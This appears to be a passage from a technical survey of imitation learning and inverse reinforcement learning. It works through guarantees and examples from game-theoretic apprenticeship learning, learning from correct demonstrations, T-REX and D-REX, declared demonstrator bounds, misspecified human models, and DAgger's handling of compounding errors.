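In these driving tests, the researchers picked one of the learned policies by inspection instead of mixing them. The theory guarantees that at least one policy in the collection is nearly as good as the demonstrator or better, but which one depends on the true weights. A person who chooses among them therefore gives the learner feedback that the demonstrations didn't contain.

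### A game against the worst reward

Feature matching makes the learner perform about as well as the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator is bad. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, show that the learner can outperform a bad demonstrator if the learner knows whether each feature is good or bad, even without knowing how much each one matters.

They treat the problem as a game. The learner picks a mixture of policies, and an opponent picks the weights that make the learner look worst compared with the demonstrator. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The learner wants the largest lead that it can secure against any such weights, which is called the value of the game, v*:

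v* = max over mixtures, min over weights, of w · (μ(mixture) − μ_E)

This value is never negative. A theorem of von Neumann shows that the value of such a game is the same whichever player moves first. If the opponent picked the weights first, the learner could respond with the optimal policy for those weights, which earns at least as much as the demonstrator.

The value is positive if some mixture beats the demonstrator on every feature. In the courier example, the ring road scores 0.7 on both features, against the demonstrator's 0.6 and 0.4. The learner can guarantee a slightly larger gain by taking the ring road on 80% of trips and the fast road on 20%. Its totals are then 0.76 and 0.56, each 0.16 above the demonstrator's, so it earns 0.16 more whatever the weights are. Under the true weights, it earns 0.60 instead of 0.44.

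If the ring road didn't exist, the learner could gain speed only by giving up quietness. The value of the game would be 0, and the learner could guarantee no more than the demonstrator's 0.44, even though the quiet road earns 0.8. So even when the demonstrator is far from optimal, the learner may have no safe way to improve on it.

The improvement also disappears if the learner isn't sure whether a feature is good or bad. Noise, for example, might be good for the driver of an ice-cream van, who wants people to hear it coming. Syed and Schapire allow for this uncertainty by including each feature twice, once with its sign reversed. The opponent can then punish any difference from the demonstrator, in either direction, so the best the learner can do is match the demonstrator.

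To solve the game, their algorithm starts with equal weights and computes the optimal policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst compared with the demonstrator, and repeats. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

Syed and Schapire tried this in their own driving simulator, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions. Feature matching reproduced this demonstrator's 1.1 collisions per second, while the new method drove just as fast with 0.5. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The new method drove at medium speed, hit nothing and stayed on the road. But it got the same results on all these measures without a demonstrator, so this improvement came from knowing which features were good, and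 the demonstrations seem to have added nothing.

### Learning to answer from correct examples

Language models often learn from examples of good answers in a training stage called supervised fine-tuning. A maths question can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or wording, but the model needs to produce only one. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study what learning from such examples can guarantee. They treat each question as a state and each complete answer as a single action.

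Any guarantee about new questions needs some limit on what the learner considers possible. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator belongs to a known, limited class of policies, which requires a model of how particular people write their solutions. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the true reward belongs to a known, limited class R of reward functions, and they let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. They prove that this assumption is strictly weaker for an optimal demonstrator. Any limited class of demonstrators can be converted into a class of rewards that is no larger, by counting an answer as correct if the demonstrator might give it. Converting rewards into demonstrators can produce an enormous class, because each reward function allows many ways of choosing among the correct answers.

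Maximum likelihood, the standard training method, picks the policy that gives the demonstrated answers the highest probability. It works well if the class of demonstrators is small and contains the true one, but it can fail if only the class of rewards is limited.

Suppose every question has two possible answers, yes and no. One candidate reward function always counts only "no" as correct, and the other always counts both answers as correct. The first is the true reward function, so the demonstrator always answers "no", but those examples fit both functions. If the learner considers every policy that is always correct under at least one of the two, maximum likelihood makes it answer "no" to the questions in its data but doesn't constrain its answers to new ones. A policy that answers "no" to the questions in the data and "yes" to all others therefore maximizes likelihood. A policy that always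 answers "no" has the same likelihood, and a real neural network would probably learn that one, so the example shows only that maximum likelihood doesn't ensure success.

A second failure can occur however the learner breaks ties. To keep the class of policies small, the learner might consider just one policy for each reward function, which picks uniformly at random among all the answers that function accepts. Suppose there is one question with 200 possible answers. The true reward function accepts 101 of them and a false one accepts 100. They share one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. The false function's policy gives that answer a probability of 1/100, slightly more than the true function's 1/101, so maximum likelihood selects the false one. The learner is then correct 1% of the time, and more examples only increase the wrong policy's relative likelihood.

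Joshi and colleagues' own learner avoids both failures by looking for answers that many candidate reward functions accept. In the simplest case, where answers are either right or wrong and the demonstrator is always right, it gives each candidate a weight of 1 and then processes the examples one at a time:

1. It picks the answer whose supporters, the candidates that accept it, have the largest total weight.
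2. It looks at the demonstrator's answer and removes every candidate that rejects it.
3. It doubles the weight of every remaining candidate that rejects the learner's own answer.

In the example with 200 answers, both candidates accept the shared answer, so the learner gives it immediately.

The third step works even though the learner never finds out whether its own answer was wrong, because the total weight can never increase. The learner chose the answer whose accepting candidates had the greatest total weight, so the candidates that accept only the demonstrator's answer weigh no more together than those that accept only the learner's. Doubling the first group's weight and removing the second group therefore can't raise the total. The true reward function always accepts the demonstrator's answer, so the learner never removes it, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes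 it weighs 2^M, which can't exceed the initial total of |R|, the number of candidates. The learner therefore makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, or 19 for a million candidates. A simple majority vote, without the doubling, can make a number of mistakes proportional to |R|.

This is still open-loop learning, since the learner's answers don't affect which examples it sees. It can process a fixed dataset of m examples once. To answer a new question, it picks a random point in that process and answers as it would have at that point. With an optimal demonstrator, its expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by an amount of order

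log|R| / m

so twice as many examples halve the error. If the demonstrator has a suboptimality gap of up to Δ, the learner adjusts the weights more gently, because a single bad example shouldn't rule out the true reward function. The shortfall is then of order

√(Δ log|R| / m) + log|R| / m

When the first term dominates, halving the error takes four times as many examples.

The learner matches the demonstrator's performance without reproducing its style, which may be impossible to learn. For instance, if every answer to every question is correct, a learner that knows this needs no examples to get full marks. But no number of examples would let it predict which answers a particular demonstrator prefers on unseen questions.

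### Giving more than one answer

The slower rate for imperfect demonstrators turns out to be a consequence of giving only one answer. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, let the learner give k answers and count only the best. Their table of results for a class of N reward functions simplifies to this, leaving out constants and the number of extra examples needed for high confidence:

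| Answers given | Examples needed for error ε, optimal demonstrator | Examples needed for error ε, any demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| One | log N / ε | log N / ε² |
| k, at least two | log N / (ε log k) | log N / (ε log k) |

For example, suppose a question has two possible answers and the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. To be right at least 51% of the time, a learner that gives one answer has to work out which answer the demonstrator gives more often. This takes on the order of 10,000 examples because the difference is so small. If the learner may give two answers, it can give both and needs no examples.

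Chakraborty and Ma prove that the ε² is unavoidable in general for a single answer. They also consider a stricter test, in which one policy must do as well as the demonstrator under every reward function in the class. Under this test, allowing two answers instead of one still gives the faster rate, but allowing more than two may not improve it further.

The comparison favors the learner because it compares the best of the learner's k answers with the demonstrator's single answer. A correct answer among the k is useful only to someone who can identify it. A verifier that can identify it supplies information about the goal that the demonstrations lacked. Chakraborty and Ma leave open how much is lost when the verifier makes mistakes.

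### Faster rates for inverse reinforcement learning

The methods so far match the reward the demonstrator earns without trying to find the true reward function. With stronger assumptions, a learner can do both. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study tasks with many steps, rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and entropy-regularised policies, which vary their choices but favour better actions. They also assume that different weights always lead to different behaviour, which excludes feature sets that could express potential shaping.

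Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's learner picks the reward weights under which the demonstrations look closest to optimal, with a bonus for entropy. They measure the difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's behaviour by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of whole sequences of states and actions. If some weights reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, this difference shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for IRL had errors that shrank only as 1/√n.

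The lost reward may shrink more slowly than the squared error in the weights. The squared error falls as 1/n, so the error itself falls as 1/√n. The bound on lost reward also falls as 1/√n in general, but it improves to 1/n if all the actions the demonstrator takes in a given state are equally good, as they are for an optimal demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues found the same pattern for single answers.

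If no weights reproduce the demonstrator exactly, the learner still converges at the faster rate to the best match its features allow, but that match may be poor. Leaving aside the computation each method needs, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that IRL is preferable when a few features explain the demonstrator's goal but its policy is hard to describe. They favour behaviour cloning when the policy is simple and no available reward function explains it.

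### What the guarantees require

These results all depend on the true reward being in the class the learner considers. Suppose the courier finds a shortcut across somebody's garden that scores 1 for speed and 0 for quietness, just like the fast road. It could use the shortcut on 60% of trips and still match the demonstrator's totals. This wouldn't contradict the proof, because its assumption fails when no feature records damage to gardens.

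If the features omit only a small part of the reward, the harm is limited. When the best weighted sum of features is within e of the true reward in every state, Syed and Schapire's bound allows an extra loss of up to 2e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, that is 2, on a scale where the largest possible total is 100. With an error of 0.5, it is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. The learner can't tell how large the error is from the fact that its feature totals match the demonstrator's.

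Adding features or candidate rewards makes the class more likely to contain the true reward, but it also increases the number of demonstrations needed. The growth is slow in Joshi and colleagues' result, where squaring the number of candidates only doubles the number of demonstrations. But they count a neural network with N 32-bit parameters as up to 2^(32N) candidates, so for a billion parameters the guarantee would be meaningless without tens of billions of demonstrations. Their algorithm would also have to keep a separate weight for each candidate, which is impossible at that scale. Their result gives a reason to look for alternatives to maximum likelihood, but the algorithm isn't yet a practical way to train a language model.

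The methods for longer tasks also require knowing how the environment responds to actions, since they repeatedly compute optimal policies for new rewards. This is easy for a language model writing an answer, because each new word is added to the text, but it can be the hardest part for a robot. Syed and Schapire sketch a way to estimate the transition probabilities from the demonstrations, treating rarely visited states and actions as dead ends. With 100 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.1, the main term in their bound is 500 million demonstrations, before a logarithmic factor. Some of the methods in Cevher's lecture learn from trials in the environment instead. One needs a policy whose trials already cover all the relevant features, and a later one removes this requirement by giving the learner a bonus for trying actions it is uncertain about.

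Even when every assumption holds, these theorems compare the learner with the demonstrator, not with the best possible policy. More demonstrations are guaranteed to reduce only the learner's loss from imperfect matching, not the demonstrator's own shortfall from the best policy. If the examples come from a student who solves 70% of the problems, the success rate that Joshi and colleagues guarantee approaches 70% as the number of examples grows. Their learner may do better, but the theorem ensures a perfect score only if the student's answers are always correct.

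## When fixed data allow the learner to beat the demonstrator

To do better than an imperfect demonstrator without new feedback, a learner needs information beyond the demonstrator's choices, such as which of two demonstrations was better or how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy.

### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose again that the courier's demonstrator always takes the left road, worth 6, and has never driven the right one. In one world the right road is worth 10, and in another it is worth −4. The middle road is worth −5 in both, so the learner can ignore it. The record is the same in both worlds, so any learning method goes right with the same probability p in each.

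In the first world, the learner loses 4 whenever it goes left, an average of 4(1 − p) per trip. In the second, it loses 10 whenever it goes right, an average of 10p. Raising p reduces one loss and increases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

4(1 − p) = 10p, so p = 2/7

The loss is then 20/7, or about 2.86 per trip, in both worlds. No method that relies on this record alone can guarantee a smaller loss. Going right would be the better bet if the learner gave the first world a probability above 5/7, but nothing in the record supports one probability over another.

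Suppose the courier takes the right-hand road once, and someone who has seen both kinds of trip honestly reports which was better. The courier then knows which road to take, and loses at most 10 on that one trip. Without the trial, the best guarantee is a loss of at most 8.6 over three trips and 11.4 over four, so the trial gives a better guarantee from four trips on. If the right-hand road might be worth −1,000, the courier could lose 1,006 on the trial, which would then give a better guarantee only from 253 trips on.

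A fixed record can also remove the limit if it contains the missing comparison. The courier would learn as much from one recorded trip to the right, labeled as better than a trip to the left, as from making that trip itself.

### Ranked demonstrations

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a condition that guarantees the learner will beat the demonstrator. They assume that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The condition is:

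J(π\*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ)

The left side is the demonstrator's suboptimality gap, where J(D) is the average total true reward of the demonstrations. The term ε_Φ on the right is the largest difference on any one feature between the feature totals of the learner's policy and those of the optimal policy. The last term accounts for error in the learned reward, and ‖ε‖ is the largest such error in any state. The error is doubled because the learned reward may be too high in states the learner visits and too low in states the optimal policy visits. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the error over all later steps.

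The terms on the right add up to an upper limit on the learner's gap, so the condition requires the demonstrator's gap to exceed this limit. With γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.1 contributes 2. If ε_Φ is 1, the limit is 3, and the learner is certain to beat any demonstrator with a larger gap. Worse demonstrators are therefore easier to beat, provided the learner can still infer a good reward from them. If the learner's policy is exactly optimal under the learned reward, ε_Φ drops out, because the truly optimal policy cannot score higher under that reward.

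The condition is better for explaining success than predicting it, because calculating the demonstrator's gap or the reward error requires knowing the true reward. It does show that the learned reward's accuracy is worth improving, and rankings help with that. Each ranked pair of demonstrations rules out all the reward weights that would give the worse one a higher total reward. A strict ranking also rules out the constant reward. Under some simplifying assumptions, a random correct comparison eliminates half of the remaining wrong weights, so seven comparisons eliminate more than 99%. Real comparisons are rarely so informative, because demonstrations by the same person tend to be similar.

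T-REX, a method from 2019, starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a neural network to score each state so that better demonstrations have higher total scores. The network's predicted probability that demonstration j is better than demonstration i is exp(total of j) / (exp(total of i) + exp(total of j)), and training maximises the probability of the given rankings. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy using the scores as rewards. Brown and colleagues report that the resulting policies typically performed much better than the best demonstration.

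Their own method, D-REX, needs no human rankings:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
2. Run this policy at several noise levels. At a noise level of 0.25, for example, it takes a random action a quarter of the time.
3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more.
4. Learn a reward from these rankings as in T-REX, and optimise it.

D-REX showed early on that a learner could beat its demonstrator without human rankings or rewards. In tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, it beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks, by 77% and 418% on the robots. In Q\*bert, it scored 22,544 against a best demonstration of 850, but by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Pong was the exception, where it scored −9.5 against the demonstrations' average of 3.7. The published scores overstate somewhat what a user could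 expect, because each is the best of three training runs, chosen using the true reward, which a real user wouldn't have.

D-REX wouldn't help the courier. Noise makes the cloned policy take the middle and right roads equally often, so D-REX would rate those two roads the same, and both below the left road. These rankings don't depend on what the right road is worth, so the limit of 20/7 still applies. If the right road is worth 10, more noise lowers the average reward from 6 to about 3.7, as D-REX assumes, but the ranking of individual trips is wrong whenever a noisy run takes the best road.

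Atari games give the method more to learn from, because a long game contains many good and bad moves. In the submarine game Seaquest, the learned reward included a large penalty for an imminent collision with an enemy. A learner can infer that collisions are bad from a demonstrator that avoids only some of them, and can then avoid them more reliably than the demonstrator did. This works when the demonstrator's mistakes look like noise, but not when it makes the same mistake every time.

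### Several imperfect demonstrators

Instead of rankings, Kim and colleagues use a declared bound on each demonstrator's gap. With several demonstrators, they keep only the reward functions that respect every bound:

gap of demonstrator k under r ≤ ε_k, for every k

Suppose the courier's first demonstrator always goes left and has a declared bound of 4. A second demonstrator takes the right road half the time and the middle road half the time, and has a declared bound of 8. If the right road is worth 10, the second demonstrator earns 2.5 on average and has a gap of 7.5, which is within its bound. If the right road is worth −4, it earns −4.5 on average and has a gap of 10.5, which exceeds its bound, so the learner can discard that world. The learner then goes right and earns 10, more than either demonstrator, even though the second demonstrator is worse than the first.

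Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. It shrinks the set if and only if the new bound is smaller than the largest gap the new demonstrator would have under any remaining reward function. In the example, a bound of 11 would have excluded neither world. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test that is sufficient but not necessary:

new bound < α / N

α is the share of the new demonstrator's discounted time spent on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and N is the number of pairs that earlier demonstrators visited. The test works because a reward function that assigns the same positive value to every previously visited pair, and zero to the others, fits all the earlier demonstrators. With N = 100 and α = 0.2, the bound must be below 0.002. This is less strict than it looks, because the theory assumes nonnegative rewards that add up to 1 over all pairs, so a typical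 reward is tiny.

Their two recovery theorems concern the gap that the truly optimal policy would have under the worst remaining reward function. If this gap is zero, the optimal policy is optimal under everything left in the set. The first theorem applies when the demonstrators, or some mixture of them, come close to optimal behaviour:

worst gap ≤ ‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε

Here d is the occupancy measure of the mixture, d\* is the occupancy measure of the optimal policy, and ε is the average declared bound in the mixture. The distance between d and d\* is the sum of their differences over all state-action pairs.

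The second theorem doesn't need a good demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator always drives the middle road, which has a true gap of 15, and the declared bound is also 15. A wrong reward function might value the left road at 12 and the other two correctly. Under this function, the right road has a gap of 2 and still beats the middle road by 15, so the middle road's gap is 2 + 15 = 17. This exceeds the bound, so the learner can discard the function, even though its error is about a road the demonstrator never drove.

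In general, for a chosen tolerance δ, a reward function is seriously wrong if the optimal policy's gap under it exceeds δ. For each such function, the theorem requires a demonstrator and a comparison reward that meet three conditions. The optimal policy must be optimal under the comparison reward, the demonstrator's gap under that reward must be at most its declared bound and within δ of it, and switching to the wrong reward must increase the optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator. The demonstrator's gap under the wrong reward then exceeds its bound, so every seriously wrong function is ruled out. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough for this.

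These bounds have to be both valid and nearly exact. A declared bound of 20 for the middle road would not rule out the wrong reward function, and a bound of 14 would rule out the true one. Someone who knows that a demonstrator falls 15 short already knows a good deal about the true reward. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while monitoring validation performance, but measuring performance requires some other source of information about the goal.

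A constant reward function stays in the set even when the bounds are perfect, so Kim and colleagues choose the reward function that most separates the average demonstrator from a policy known to be much worse, such as random behaviour.

### When counting choices misleads

The standard alternative, maximum-entropy IRL, assumes that each demonstrator chooses noisily according to the exponential formula, and it looks for the reward that makes all the demonstrations most likely. Kim and colleagues show that bad demonstrators can outweigh a good one. Suppose one demonstrator takes the better of two actions 99% of the time, with a declared bound of 0.01, and two others always take the worse action, with a declared bound of 1. With β = 1 for everyone, maximum-entropy IRL assigns the worse action a reward about 0.7 higher. The declared-bounds method avoids this error because a bound of 1 is so loose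 that the two bad demonstrators' data don't rule out any reward. Giving bad demonstrators a smaller β helps maximum-entropy IRL, but for any fixed positive value, enough of them will still make it rate the worse action higher.

Their counterexample for ranking methods is less damaging. It has three actions and four demonstrators. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two nearly always take the second-best, and one always takes the worst. The data rank each of the first three demonstrators above the last, but don't compare the first three with one another. Since the total reward is fixed and two of the three comparisons mostly favour the second-best action, the ranking method gives that action all the reward. Adding the two comparisons in which the best demonstrator beats the middling ones moves all the reward to the best action, so the example shows a danger only of incomplete rankings.

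Kim and colleagues tested their method in a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that offer shortcuts. In one series of demonstrators, each knew one more portal than the last, until the twentieth was optimal. In the other series, each knew a different single portal. The table gives the optimal policy's gap under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| What the demonstrators know | Declared bounds, 1 demonstrator | Declared bounds, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
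|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| A different single portal each | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second row is more impressive because no demonstrator was close to optimal. But the measure only checks whether the optimal policy does well under the learned reward. A constant reward would score a perfect zero, so the table doesn't show how much true reward a policy trained on the learned function would earn.

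They also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to score answers to arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. They tested whether the model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. With declared bounds, it did so 64% of the time after learning from one demonstrator and 75% after learning from all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, worse than guessing. The experiment shows that the method can combine partial skills in a language model, but real people rarely label their mistakes "unknown", and the researchers didn't train a policy on the scores.

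### Separating goals from mistakes

All these methods start with some knowledge of the demonstrator's mistakes, such as a ranking, a bound or a formula for errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner can't infer both the mistakes and the goal from behaviour without further assumptions.

Their argument treats behaviour as the joint result of a reward function and a planner, which is the rule by which a person turns goals into actions. At least three pairs explain a demonstrator who always goes left:

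- The planner picks the best road, and left is worth the most.
- The planner picks the worst road, and left is worth the least.
- The planner goes left whatever the reward is, and every road is worth the same.

The learner should go left in the first case and avoid left in the second, while in the third it doesn't matter. Similar pairs exist for any behaviour, so more demonstrations can't distinguish the two cases in a pair.

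Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. But as Skalse and Abate summarise the result, preferring planners and rewards that are simple when taken together still admits degenerate solutions. The third explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A full account of someone's goals and biases already determines that behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the third explanation and may be far more complicated.

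Rohin Shah and colleagues ran into this problem in a 2019 study of whether a neural network could learn human biases. Shah said on the AI research podcast AXRP that they trained a planner and a reward function together to reproduce simulated human behaviour in small grid worlds. Without further assumptions, the pair reproduced the behaviour, but optimising the learned reward earned about zero on average, as optimising a random reward function would have.

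Two kinds of extra information improved the results. In one version, the researchers gave the network the true rewards for some of the tasks, so it could learn the planner from those and use it to infer the rewards in the others. In the other, they first trained the planner to act optimally and then adjusted it to fit the human behaviour, which made it unlikely to end up at the "picks the worst road" explanation. Both versions assume that people plan in similar ways across tasks.

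Known rewards may be hard to get outside a simulation. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets give twice the chance of winning and so should be worth exactly twice as much as one. But this relies on people treating probabilities rationally, and whether they do is part of what the researchers want to find out.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore rules out learning from imperfect people's behaviour alone, but not learning from that behaviour combined with assumptions about how they plan. Shah's experiments suggest that fairly ordinary assumptions can exclude the most absurd explanations. Whether they also exclude subtler errors depends on how closely the assumed planner resembles the real one.

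### How accurate the model of mistakes must be

Nobody has a perfect model of human decision-making, so it matters how much error reward inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner assumes an optimal demonstrator, it cannot tolerate any departure from that assumption. If the learner instead assumes the exponential formula, it still infers a reward with the correct optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. To recover the correct ranking of all policies, the formula must be right in every respect except β. The courier's demonstrator doesn't meet even the weaker requirement, because it always takes the second-best road.

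*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports both negative and positive results. The negative result is a theorem about tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset and any assumed model of the human, however small the allowed error in the model, there is a possible human who fits within that error but leads the learner to a badly wrong reward, with a squared error in its parameters of more than half the largest possible value. The proof constructs this human by changing the probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. Such a person might strongly favour pressing a pedal by 41.7% but not by 41.8%, which is possible but unlikely.

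The good news is a bound that applies under more natural conditions:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The model's error is the KL divergence between the person's real and predicted choices, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of the observed choices falls as the reward parameters move away from their best fit. The condition behind it, strong log-concavity, roughly means that if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Many ordinary biases seem to satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where it fails.

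Hong and colleagues apply the bound to short-sighted people and to people with false beliefs about how the environment works, and in both cases a small bias allows only a small error. Skalse and Abate found that a tiny mistake about the discount factor can ruin the inferred reward, but they allow every possible reward function, including those that differ by potential shaping. Hong and colleagues remove that ambiguity by assuming that the data would identify a unique set of parameters if the model were right.

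Their experiments go further in this direction. Each task had only one unknown number, which was the reward for reaching a goal in the grid worlds and the position of the landing pad in the game Lunar Lander. With simulated biases, small errors in the learner's assumed model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. As they shifted the learner's assumed model from near-optimal play towards the imitation policy, the error in the inferred landing position shrank.

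This is good evidence that better models of people help when the goal is nearly known, but weaker evidence that they help a learner that has to find out what matters. Skalse and Abate prove that with unrestricted rewards, a tiny change in the observed behaviour can produce an almost maximal error under any model that varies smoothly with the reward. Their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between all their options, so considering only people with clear preferences might avoid the worst cases.

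### Demonstrators who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees a person's actions but not the rewards while the person is still learning what works.

The first assumption is only that the person is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per step compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. If there is just one state, the observer can do almost as well as the person by always copying the person's previous action. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the upper bound on the person's loss. With several states, the observer copies the last action it saw the person take in each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

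If this assumption were true, it would solve the courier's two-world problem. A demonstrator that goes left forever while the right road is worth 10 loses 4 on every trip, so it isn't a no-regret learner. An observer that trusted the assumption would rule out the world where the right road is worth 10, just as it would if it assumed the demonstrator was optimal.

The observer still can't learn the full reward function. Someone who always takes the first action has no regret whether that action is the only good one or all the actions are equally good. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that because of such cases, every prediction method can have an error that never shrinks on average.

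The observer can learn more from a person who keeps choosing among all the actions according to the exponential formula, using estimates that gradually approach the true values. The observer counts how often the person takes each action and estimates the rewards from the logarithms of the frequencies. If the person's total error over T steps grows in proportion to √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error goes to zero. The observer has to know β and fix the sum of the rewards. The estimates become unreliable when the person takes some actions very rarely.

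Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a film service watching a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The service can learn to recommend thrillers by watching a no-regret viewer. If it then loses the rights to its thrillers, it can work out the second-best genre only if the viewer kept watching other genres often enough to show which of them they preferred.

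## Errors in states the demonstrations never showed

A learner that only has to copy its demonstrator doesn't need to infer the demonstrator's goals. It still has to act in every state it reaches, and the demonstrations may not cover all of them. The standard answer to how much harm these gaps do over a long task dates from around 2010 and met a serious objection in 2024.

### How one mistake leads to others

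Suppose a courier clones a demonstrator's route through 100 junctions. At each junction on the route, it takes the wrong turn with probability ε = 0.001. If each mistake affected only that junction, the courier would get an average of 0.1 junctions wrong per trip. But a wrong turn takes it into streets the demonstrations don't cover, where its training gives it little guidance. In the worst case, it gets every junction wrong for the rest of the trip.

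The chance that the first mistake comes at junction t is at most ε. That mistake can spoil the junction itself and all the later ones, which makes T − t + 1 junctions on a route of T. Adding this up over the whole route gives

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

For 100 junctions, the result is about 5 lost junctions per trip, fifty times the 0.1 above. For 200 junctions it is about 20, so doubling the trip length quadruples the loss.

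*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general bound. If each step costs between 0 and 1, a cloned policy's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εT². On some tasks, the excess cost does grow this fast.

### Trial runs and questions

Besides studying the recorded demonstrations, the learner may be able to run its own policy and see which states it reaches. It may also be able to ask the demonstrator what to do in those states. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) compares these three situations. The table leaves out constants, and u is roughly the largest loss in total reward from one wrong action if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards.

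| What the learner has | Most it can lose compared with the demonstrator | With ε = 0.001, T = 100, u = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | εT² | 10 |
| Demonstrations and trial runs | εT | 0.1 |
| Demonstrations, trial runs and the demonstrator's answers | uεT | 0.3 |

Asking questions gives a worse bound than not asking because ε measures something different in each row, as one of Swamy and colleagues' examples shows. A learner walks along a cliff, and one wrong step leaves it at the bottom for good. Suppose it has a 10% chance of stepping off at the start and copies the demonstrator perfectly at the other 99 steps. Its average error measured only in the demonstrator's states is 0.1/100 = 0.001, but it loses an average of 10 steps per run.

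A learner that can run its policy would detect the problem by comparing the states it visits with those in the demonstrations, much as feature matching does. The comparison would show that it spends about 10% of its time at the bottom of a cliff where the demonstrator never went. To reduce the average difference to 0.001, it can fall in no more than 0.1% of runs, which loses an average of 0.1 steps per run.

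Trial runs help because the learner sees the consequences of its own mistakes, even though it gets no new information about the goal. But the learner has to explore, and it also faces a harder search. With three possible actions at each of 20 steps, and a different state after every sequence of actions, there are about 3.5 billion possible runs to consider. A learner that only has to match the demonstrator's action in given states faces 20 separate choices among three actions.

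In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested the value of trial runs by training the same small network in two ways on recorded human driving. One copy learned by behaviour cloning. The other practised in a simulator, where it earned reward for staying close to the human driver's recorded position and speed, and nobody labelled the new states it reached. On a benchmark where the surrounding cars react to the learner, the cloned network scored 32.36 and the one trained in the simulator scored 86.51.

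That gap probably overstates what practice alone contributes. The simulator ended a run with a penalty whenever the car hit something or left the road, so practice also gave the network information about the goal that the cloned network never received. Cloning can also score far above 32. The best earlier planner in the comparison, which learned from recordings with a more elaborate design, scored 83.31.

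### How DAgger works

Ross and colleagues' own method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), uses questions as well as trial runs:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the learner trains a policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner runs its current policy and records the states it reaches.
3. The demonstrator labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
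4. The learner adds the new labels to all the old ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, and at the end keeps the policy that does best on a validation test.

In the simplest version, the learner's own actions determine where each run goes, even when they are wrong, and the demonstrator's labels are used only for training. If the courier takes a wrong turn, it therefore collects labels in the streets where it gets lost, and training on them gives its next policy some ability to get back.

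The guarantee comes from comparing two runs. In one, the learner acts for the first t steps and the demonstrator finishes. In the other, the demonstrator takes over one step earlier. The runs differ only if the learner and the demonstrator disagree at step t, and a disagreement increases the loss by at most u, because the demonstrator takes every later step. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end takes T such comparisons, so the total increase is at most uTε, where ε is now the learner's average error in the states it reaches itself. DAgger's full bound adds a constant, and the number of rounds DAgger needs grows roughly in proportion to uT.

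The bound therefore depends on u. If a courier can get back on its route within three junctions of a wrong turn, u is about 3. At the cliff, recovery is impossible, so u is about 100 and the bound returns to 10, the same as for cloning. Swamy and colleagues prove that this weakness extends beyond DAgger. When mistakes are irreversible, an error rate of κ in a single state can lead to a total loss on the order of κT², even if the demonstrator answers every question. The remedy in such cases is to make fewer mistakes in the first place.

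The bound is also useful only if ε is small, which means some policy available to the learner must fit the demonstrator's answers in all the states visited during training. More rounds won't help if the demonstrator's behaviour in strange situations is too complicated for the learner's network.

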